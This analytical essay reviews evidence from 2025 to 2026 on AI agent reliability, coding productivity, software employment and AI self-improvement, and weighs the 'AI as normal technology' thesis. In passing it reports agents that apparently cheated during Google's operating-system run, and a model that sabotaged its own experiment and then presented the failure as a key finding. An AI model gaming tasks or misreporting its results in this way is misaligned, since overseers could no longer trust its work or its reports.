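Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. They also handled broken tools better than reworded requests, such as a customer saying "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

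The overall score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, makes progress look somewhat smaller than it was. Two ninths of it measures how well agents cope with faults and changed formats, and most models were already so good at both that this part had little room to rise. The score also excludes safety, where newer models improved markedly. Rabanser and colleagues left it out for a good reason, because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. But a reader who sees only the nearly flat line for GAIA will miss a real improvement.

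The tests were also narrow. The researchers ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the layer of code and tools that lets a model act as an agent, and they have not yet tested leading products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Those products might behave more consistently.

### Two agents that both score 70%

To see why accuracy isn't enough, suppose two agents each complete 70% of a company's tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 70% and fails at the other 30%. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of success each time it attempts any task.

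Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes with this formula:

*consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²*

Here *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. For the steady agent, *p* is either 1 or 0, and (2p − 1)² equals 1 in both cases, so it gets a perfect score of 1. For the erratic agent, *p* is 0.7 throughout, which gives 0.4², or 0.16. (With only five attempts per task, chance would push its measured score up to about 0.33 on average, so the experiment flatters erratic agents a little.)

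The company can use the steady agent fairly easily. Once its staff learn which tasks the agent can't do, they give those to a person and let the agent do the rest unchecked. They have to check everything the erratic agent does, because it would complete any given task five times in a row only 17% of the time.

But the erratic agent is better when checking an answer takes almost no effort, because the company can let it try again until it succeeds. At least one of five attempts will succeed 99.8% of the time, while retrying never gets the steady agent beyond 70%. Inconsistency is therefore a serious obstacle when people have to check the work, but a minor one when a program can. Time horizons are growing fastest on tasks that a program can check, so agents could become very useful for those tasks without becoming much more consistent.

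The formula for outcome consistency also gives a score of 1 to an agent that never solves a task and 0 to one that solves it half the time. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore looks less reliable, even though it is more useful. This may help explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their attempts vary more. The formula can't explain the whole result, because outcome consistency is only a ninth of the overall score.

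### Open-world evaluations and the $916 operating system

Researchers can repeat a customer-service task five times, but repeating a software project that takes an agent several days would be very expensive. In April 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues proposed "open-world evaluations" for such long tasks, as part of a project named CRUX. In these evaluations, an agent attempts a long real-world task, usually once, and the experimenters describe in detail what it did. AI companies had already published many such accounts, but the CRUX researchers wanted the evaluations to follow common rules and be run by independent evaluators.

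They soon had an example to criticise. In May 2026 Google launched its model Gemini 3.5 Flash and an agent app, Antigravity 2.0, and announced that a team of agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for about $900. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Narayanan and four colleagues raised several objections:

- The "single prompt" was thousands of lines long, and Google didn't disclose how many attempts it took to write.
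- Google said the final run needed no human guidance or corrections, but didn't define what would have counted. Its engineers had built machinery to stop and restart stuck agents, and they repeated the task with new safeguards after agents in an earlier run appeared to cheat.
- Toy operating systems are a common undergraduate project with plenty of public examples. Google acknowledged that agents might have reproduced existing code, but reported no check for it.
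- Google released neither the prompt nor the code nor the logs, so nobody outside the company could investigate.

These objections concern the evidence, and the agents may still have done everything Google claimed. The critics credited Google with publishing the exact cost ($916.92) and the amount of text processed (2.6 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write). They also conceded that the experiment adds to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods, with little or no human help, "making progress without getting stuck or confused".

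That concession weakens the common argument that small errors must accumulate until a long task fails. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time and never corrected a mistake would finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Agents that keep making progress for days must be catching and fixing many of their own errors.

An open-world evaluation with one run can show that an agent is able to complete a task, but not how often it would succeed on repeated attempts. Companies also choose which runs to publicise. The authors have one method that measures consistency on short tasks and another that explores ability on long ones. Neither method yet measures whether agents complete multi-day projects consistently, which is what matters most to an employer.

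### Two independent tests

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) called this "still a failed task", because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a cluttered chart.

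In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported a further round in November, in which none of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This is good evidence for the view in "AI as Normal Technology" that benchmark scores are a poor guide to useful work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for relying on agents to check their own work.

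However, Epoch's test mainly measures quality. A model that produces the same mediocre chart every time would be consistent but still fail. So the results support the broader claim that models do worse at real work than on benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence about consistency.

Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency directly with questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants of a question. For the weakest model, the share it got right at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it got right consistently.

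Some of the drop among the best models is expected when they must answer correctly four times in a row. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would get all four answers right only 89% of the time. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong, so the exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters less to an agent that works mainly with text. The exam consists of single questions, without the tools and repeated steps that agents use.

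GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score for consistency, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, but it was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Employers need both consistency on easy questions and skill at the job, which are evidently different things.

### Whether better models would remove the limit

The evidence mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the facts. Reliability has improved, but less than capability. It is much less clear that this gap supports a forecast of change over decades, because reliability is a property of the AI system, and developers are trying to improve it.

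Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They accept that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, but consider this almost irrelevant in practice because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

The second half of that answer is weak, because capability can catch up with what a particular job requires. A harder benchmark doesn't make an airline's refund requests harder. If agents handle 99.9% of those requests correctly, the airline can use them even if they do badly on the newest test.

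There are signs of this already. Calibration (the match between confidence and success) and safety both improved noticeably in recent models, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers trained for them deliberately. Developers could presumably train for consistency too. At Epoch AI, Fable 5.1 became good enough to produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time. Hong and colleagues dropped the task from their test, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work. An AI research group is not a typical employer, but Epoch didn't need a long reorganisation once the model was good enough. The highest average in Epoch's test rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November reports, a large gain in under a month if the two rounds are comparable.

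So this part of the defence depends on capability. Unreliability can explain why firms have used agents cautiously so far, but it supports a prediction that they will still be cautious in 2040 only if something keeps models from improving.

The limit will disappear much sooner in some jobs than in others. An agent that makes many mistakes can still be useful if a person reviews its output, and Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely under this kind of review. If nobody reviews the output, the acceptable failure rate depends on the cost of a failure. Suppose that automating a task saves $20 and an unnoticed failure costs $500. Automation then saves money only if the agent fails less than 4% of the time. If a failure costs $50,000, the agent has to fail less than 0.04% of the time. Even if every new generation of models halved the failure rate, an employer facing the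 $50,000 loss would have to wait about seven generations longer than one facing the $500 loss.

The second employer also has to check that the agent is reliable enough, even when the model is better. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 0.04% of the time, someone has to observe about 7,500 trials without a failure. The employer may have to repeat the trials after changing models. A software company might run that many in a day, but a hospital would need longer because it would have to wait for enough patients.

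## Coding agents as the test case

Few of the obstacles described so far apply to software. No regulator has to approve a new version of a payroll program, a computer can run many of the checks, and programmers have adopted AI faster than almost anyone else. In *AI and Coder Employment*, the Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) reasoned that if generative AI is going to affect jobs substantially, the effect should appear among coders first. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of the queries in an early sample of conversations with Claude, but only 3.4% of the American workforce.

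Both camps therefore watch software closely. In *AI 2027*, coding agents are the first step towards AI that automates research. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan also called software engineering "a good leading indicator", but he meant an indicator of what happens to a profession when AI takes over its most visible task.

Many developers date the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5. *November Inflection* (2026), a note on the website of the programmer Martin Fowler, quotes the developer Simon Willison on models that cross "an invisible capability line", after which much harder coding problems become possible. Another developer, Adam Tornhill, stopped writing code by hand at about that time, after almost four decades. The Christmas holidays helped, because people who had been too busy to try the new models finally had a couple of free weeks. (So even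 here, adoption partly waited for people to have some time off.)

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company that labels code changes written by AI. Few changes had the label before June 2025, but about 90% did by April 2026. The share rose fastest after Opus 4.5 came out.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, explained why such a rapid change had not emptied the profession. They divide a software engineer's work into three layers:

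- *Decide*: work out what problem to solve, specify what to build, and plan it.
- *Execute*: design the program and write the code.
- *Deliver*: test the program, fit it into other systems, maintain it, and answer for it when it fails.

Engineers move back and forth between these layers throughout a project. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has compressed the middle layer but left the other two largely unchanged, and that better models alone won't compress them. All three layers also require people to understand the code and the business it serves, which takes time.

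The essay cites a 2019 paper which found that developers spent from 9% to 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. Narayanan estimated that the execute layer, including debugging, was "maybe one-third" of the job.

The argument is that AI will take over some decisions without shrinking the decide layer. Once every competitor can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives anyone an advantage, so people move on to harder decisions. This is a plausible account of how firms compete, and it explains why there will always be decisions left to make, but it doesn't explain how many people a firm will need to make them.

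For the deliver layer, Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons. The first is that today's AI is so unreliable that shipping important code without testing and understanding it would threaten a company's survival. This is a limit of the technology itself, so it is in tension with their statement that capability is not what protects the outer layers. The second is that society can choose to keep people accountable through norms, liability and law even if AI becomes reliable. Like their wider argument about limits outside AI, this second reason is partly a recommendation.

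Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two ways of using agents. In "vibe coding", a person tells an agent what to build and accepts the result without reading the code. In "agentic engineering", a professional supervises the agent and stays responsible for what it produces. They cite SWE-chat, a collection of logs from open-source developers. Users saved only 44% of the agents' code to their projects, and vibe-coded changes introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes written by humans alone. The essay acknowledges that these figures may not be typical, because the developers volunteered their logs. But they suggest that a firm can't replace its engineers with people who only know how to prompt an agent.

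### What a tenfold speed-up is worth

Suppose that coding is a third of the work, AI makes it ten times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. The time needed, as a share of the old total, is:

*2/3 + (1/3 ÷ 10) = 0.70*

The same work takes 30% less time, so a developer can do about 1.4 times as much (1 ÷ 0.70). An agent that wrote perfect code instantly would raise this only to 1.5. These figures depend heavily on the share of time spent coding, though, and the 2019 paper gave a very wide range for it.

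| Share of work that is coding | Overall speed-up if coding is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| One third | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 61% | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The calculation also assumes that the other layers don't change. If AI made coding ten times faster and halved the time that deciding and delivering take, a developer who used to spend a third of the day coding would be 2.7 times as productive, which is more than instant coding achieves in any row of the table. So further progress in writing code matters much less to this argument than modest progress in the work around it.

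### What developers gained

In early 2025, AI made some experienced programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 real tasks, from projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether to allow AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

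The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the developers used models from before the agent boom and fewer than half had experience with Cursor, the code editor they mostly worked in. The trial is still a useful warning about self-reports, because participants misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers from the original trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero (from 38% less to 9% more, and from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50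 an hour. The missing tasks were probably those where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is likely larger. The refusals also suggest that these developers find AI useful, since some turned down paid work rather than do without it.

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected such a gap, because people use AI for extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It found public work to inspect for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

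He and his colleagues studied company records rather than relying on impressions. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes it part of the product. They examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly count rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the goal was announced.

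AI accounts for only part of that doubling. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, and controlled for anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted the tools, gave much smaller average increases of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

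Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by only about 12%, but in one analysis the gain grew to about 50% after three months and 100% after nine. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is roughly $19 per pull request, which is cheap if the changes are useful.

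The main estimate, 1.46, is close to what the three-layer model predicts if coding is a third of the job. The full doubling is harder to fit, because making coding ten times faster would double output only if coding had taken up 56% of the work, unless something else also became faster.

### From code to products that people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains further along the production process, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task alone. Developers who had adopted all three did much more at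 every step, but the increase shrank with each step towards a finished product.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

"Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't" relies heavily on this study, but it pairs an eightfold increase in lines of code with a 30% increase in releases, and those numbers come from different sets of tools. The eightfold increase is for agents that work alongside the developer, which alone raised releases by only 20%. Either correct pairing makes the contrast larger, so the mistake doesn't weaken the argument.

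Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. Any value below 1 means the two are complements, so even unlimited code produces only a limited gain unless people also review and release more.

Releases are an imperfect measure of what gets built. A team that releases monthly may keep that schedule while putting three times as much into each version. The researchers also couldn't observe software that firms build for internal use, which is a large part of the industry.

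They did check whether people used the additional software. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces they examined, with sharp increases on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share didn't reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or people may take time to discover good ones. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest another reason, that consumer apps compete for a fairly fixed amount of attention while business software has much more room to grow.

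### Are the outer layers being automated too?

Some observers think AI will take over much more than the middle layer. In *What do coders do after AI?*, the technologist Anil Dash (2026) wrote that language models were advancing to the point where they "can virtually become entire software factories". Such a factory would test and deliver software as well as write it.

The best evidence for this comes from the company with the doubling target. Pull requests there tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half. The company dealt with the backlog mostly by having AI do the reviewing. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes on which human reviewers left written comments also fell, from 39% to 21%.

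Checking other people's code is a central part of the deliver layer, and this company handed much of it to AI within a year. No law or liability rule prevented that. Quality did not obviously collapse. Developers undid a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are crude, as He and colleagues point out, and would miss security holes or code that slowly becomes impossible to maintain.

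Narayanan and Kapoor could reply, correctly, that the company remains accountable to its customers whoever reads the code. But being accountable for code without inspecting it takes much less labour than the deliver layer does in their model. If a few engineers can take responsibility for code checked mostly by AI, the layer still exists but employs fewer people.

The same case is also relevant to Narayanan's claim in July that adaptation takes decades and "has not really started yet", even in software. Replacing half of a review process is a real reorganisation, but a small one compared with the changes he has in mind, such as software companies disappearing because every team builds its own tools. Elsewhere, AI is adding to the work of delivering software. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* described engineers finishing colleagues' incomplete vibe-coded programs,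 and open-source projects losing time to low-quality AI submissions.

The evidence on the deliver layer is mixed. There is much less evidence on the decide layer, and none of these studies measured how long people spend working out what to build.

### Layoffs

Narayanan and Kapoor looked into several companies that had reportedly cut jobs because of AI, and each time they found a better explanation. The payments company Block credited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, blamed AI for about 1,000 cuts in April, but an activist investor had already demanded savings. Many of the cuts were in various roles in its augmented-reality division, whereas cuts due to AI would presumably have hit programmers throughout the company. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press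 linked the cuts to its new deals with AI companies, but its chief executive denied that AI had anything to do with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives. Only 2% had made large job cuts because of AI they were already using, while 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI. They read this as executives falling for a misleading story. Even so, those workers in a sense lost their jobs because of AI, before the technology had diffused.

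They cite figures from New York, which in March 2025 became the first American state to add a checkbox about AI to the notices that companies must file before mass layoffs. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had. Its layoffs affected 46 people, or 0.2% of the roughly 25,000 affected in the state over the period.

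The essay's footnotes give good reasons for caution about the New York filings. AI appears only in a second menu, after a company ticks a box labelled "technological innovation or automation". Companies may prefer not to tick it, and the data cover only one state. A more basic problem is that Narayanan and Kapoor say layoffs are the wrong thing to look at, because employers mostly adjust by hiring fewer people. If so, the filings would look much the same whether or not AI was reducing the demand for programmers. They refute the claim that AI is already causing mass layoffs, but they are little evidence about jobs that employers never created.

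### Slower growth and fewer beginners

The employment figures are less comforting. Using a monthly government survey, Crane and Soto tracked employment in occupations where programming is an important skill, and compared its growth with what it would have been if coders had kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry. Coder employment is still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than before ChatGPT. After a little more than three years, that leaves roughly a tenth fewer coding jobs than the old trend would have produced. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also describes growth in coding-heavy occupations as slower but still positive.

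Narayanan and Kapoor treat the same study as reassuring, and add that some of the missing coders may have started their own businesses, which the method can't detect. That is possible, but nobody has shown how many did. The timing is a better reason for doubt, because the slowdown began around the end of 2022, three years before the agents that developers describe as a turning point. The tools available then mostly just completed lines of code, so something other than AI may have caused part of the slowdown.

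Young workers have done worst. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. Most of the change comes from reduced hiring. Older workers show no comparable gap.

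These figures cover all exposed occupations, including customer service. For software developers alone, the dashboard from Stanford and the payroll company ADP shows employment down more than 20% among those aged 22 to 25 and up more than 20% among those aged 41 to 49.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before generative AI. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to support their work.

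The three-layer model would predict something like this, because beginners mostly execute, while experienced engineers decide and deliver. The model therefore explains both why the profession survives and why it may stop hiring beginners, though the essay's confident title covers only the profession's survival. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that juniors learn to decide and deliver by executing. If firms stop training them, there may be too few senior engineers in five years. Narayanan and Kapoor left the fate of individual engineers to a later essay, but said that careers could be rocky even if overall demand stays healthy.

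### The argument from demand

Narayanan and Kapoor think there may eventually be more software engineers. When software becomes cheaper to make, people buy more of it, and if AI can't replace engineers, making more software requires more engineers.

If each engineer produces 1.4 times as much, as in the earlier arithmetic, total output has to rise by about 40% just to keep the same number employed. If productivity doubles, output has to double. In economists' terms, demand has to be elastic, meaning that when the price falls, the quantity sold rises by a larger percentage.

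The history of programming jobs supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, counts about 80,000 coders in the United States in 1965, 500,000 in 1995 and 2.5 million today, even though programming tools improved enormously. The job also changed, and only about 250,000 of today's coders are "computer programmers", who mainly write code to a specification. The rest are software developers with wider responsibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with farming, where machines eliminated most jobs because people can only eat so much.

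Demand can also grow without anyone ordering a new product. A developer who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor said colleagues now complain that his company's search engine has got worse. It hasn't changed, but they have become used to better ones.

Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to be elastic in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to think of new products. That would fit both the current slowdown in hiring and the long record of growth. It also means the slow adaptation Narayanan and Kapoor expect could hurt programmers for a while, if AI makes them more productive before firms find new uses for the software.

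### How far the case extends

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to adopt AI slowly even outside safety-critical work, because habits take time to change. Programmers instead changed their habits within months. The original claim was partly right, since the developers at He and colleagues' company needed about nine months of practice to get the full benefit. But a nine-month learning period is a very weak reason to expect change to take decades.

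Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about the effects of use were much more accurate. A seventeenfold increase in code led to 30% more releases and no measurable increase in the use of new consumer apps, and the programming profession is still growing. Someone who had known in 2024 that AI would soon write 90% of the code at some companies would probably have predicted far more disruption. But agents that can write most of a company's code have existed for only about a year, and firms are still working out how to use them.

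Narayanan and Kapoor infer that most other professions are even safer, since software has so few regulatory barriers. That seems reasonable for medicine and law, but regulation isn't the only thing that protects jobs. Demand for software engineers' work has grown for seventy years, and many occupations don't have that advantage. A company that answers customers' billing questions won't receive twice as many just because answering them has become cheaper. Its staff have neither a licensing board nor rapidly growing demand to protect them, so they could lose their jobs sooner than programmers do.

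## Whether AI that improves AI would remove the limits

Coding agents still rely on people to decide what to build. In AI research, the equivalent decision is which experiments to run. An AI that made this decision well could drive the recursive self-improvement that *AI 2027* depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor have addressed this possibility repeatedly since April 2025, and their statements are not entirely consistent.

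### What they said, in order

"AI as Normal Technology", published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, called a gradual rise in automated research more likely than a sudden leap. It also argued that AI's ability to produce new knowledge would be limited, because an AI would probably need experiments on people or organisations to learn more about medicine or economic policy than people already know. In its view, societies won't and shouldn't let developers scale up such experiments quickly.

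A month later, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AGI is not a milestone* in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. It compares artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked and had an immediate effect on the war. They think neither will be true of AGI. OpenAI once defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but nobody can test for that in a laboratory because it depends on conditions in the wider world. Definitions based on exam scores are testable, but the scores are little evidence of whether a system is useful. They conclude that businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced AGI tomorrow.

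In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they could be wrong about the bottlenecks in AI research, and that self-improvement might then bring "some discontinuities in impact", even if AI took longer to spread widely. They wanted early-warning systems for such self-improvement. That concession is hard to reconcile with the subtitle they give the essay in their list of publications, "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts", unless self-improvement doesn't count as a capability threshold.

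In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* applied the thesis even to self-improving AI and expressed doubt only in a footnote. In his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity such as self-improvement arrives.

The guide and its footnote are compatible, since one can expect a claim to hold in some case and still be less sure of it there than elsewhere. The July wording is harder to reconcile with the original essay, whose argument was supposed to apply however fast methods improved. Narayanan's full sentence does allow a reconciliation. On his wording, the framework would fail only if a discontinuity made AI's future impacts look very different from past ones, so self-improvement that stayed in the laboratory wouldn't count against it. But on that reading the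 claim is nearly empty, because it means only that the framework describes AI's impacts until they stop fitting it.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have had the same doubt almost from the start and to have given it more prominence over time. It was an aside in May 2025, a footnote in September and part of Narayanan's opening claim by July 2026. The exception therefore predates the advances of 2026. But the April 2025 claim was too strong, and they had partly admitted this within a month.

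### The keynote's four dimensions

In the same talk, Narayanan explained why he wasn't "losing sleep" over self-improvement. He thinks people treat four separate kinds of progress as one:

- *Recursive self-improvement*: an AI system builds its own successor.
- *Humanlike AI*: a system matches people across a range of mental abilities, including creativity.
- *Economically capable AI*: AI can do a wide range of economically valuable tasks.
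- *Superintelligence*: AI far exceeds the best humans.

He argues that none of these implies any of the others. He compares them to the Hawaiian islands, which explorers can call by one name from far away but need to name separately once they get close.

A company that claimed to have achieved self-improvement could mean very different things. It might mean only that a language model proposes thousands of small changes to a training process, while other software tests them and keeps the ones that work. Researchers have had programs roughly like this for years. At the other extreme, it might mean that the company's AI has replaced the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas go into AI. Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement mainly to make AI faster and more efficient, because a computer can check those gains. He doesn't expect it to make AI much more creative,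 because nobody knows how to test creativity properly.

On economic capability, he partly agrees with people who say AGI is already here. If the main barriers lie outside the models, today's models could eventually transform the economy without improving. But he thinks removing those barriers would take a couple of decades.

Narayanan uses medicine and weather forecasting as examples of limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. A new treatment often needs clinical trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, and no amount of computing can replace them. Nobody will ever forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in measuring today's conditions grow until the forecast is useless. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like weather forecasting in this way, and he and Kapoor had made a similar argument about political forecasting.

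Narayanan is right that none of the four logically implies another, but self-improvement could still make the other three much more likely, and that would be enough to worry about. His separation of the four also fails at the strong end of his own range, because an AI that had replaced the creativity of the entire research community would already be humanlike in the respect he considers hardest. The clinical-trial example is sound, since trials do delay cures, but it covers a small part of the economy and doesn't apply to an AI that processes insurance claims.

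### Two research questions and six days

Narayanan and Kapoor's team tested whether agents can do the creative part of AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as conference submissions. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't find the answers online or recall them from training, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

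The other ways to test automated research have serious problems. A benchmark needs a numerical score for the agent to improve, which excludes most open-ended questions. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences for anonymous review, but reviewers' decisions are inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

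For one of the two research questions, the agent had to find out whether researchers can split a language model's "persona", its stable patterns of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. For the other, it had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they work from, and the alarm had to go off only when accuracy had dropped.

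Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, rented processors for experiments and full web access. The graders gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the paper on tables 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

The graders thought both agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. The agents read the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They were also fairly honest, dropping attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them.

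The agents then abandoned good ideas on little evidence. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data, and used the remaining days to argue that no such alarm could work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

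More time or money probably wouldn't have helped, since both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. Criticism didn't help either. Each agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which accepted none of them in fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, they saw most of the same failures, although this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

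The study has limits, most of which the researchers disclose. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Several of the researchers were known skeptics of runaway self-improvement, and one had co-written one of the original papers. They couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. The standard was also high, since NeurIPS rejects most submissions. An agent could fall well short of that standard and still speed up a laboratory's work.

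The failure should not have changed many minds either, because before seeing any results, twelve collaborators gave a median chance of only 30% that an agent would earn a weak acceptance or better. The engineering surprised them more, since nine of the eleven who answered a question about it had expected agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

It is also unclear what the agents lacked. The researchers blame poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving, but the persona paper scored highest on originality, with 3 out of 4. Some co-authors think the agents simply became locked into their early conclusions.

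One result suggests how developers might overcome the problem. If AI reviewers can recognise bad research, open-ended research would become partly checkable, and developers could use the reviewers' verdicts to train AI to do better research, much as they use automatic tests to train it to write better code. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the reviewers are that good, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

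### What Anthropic reports

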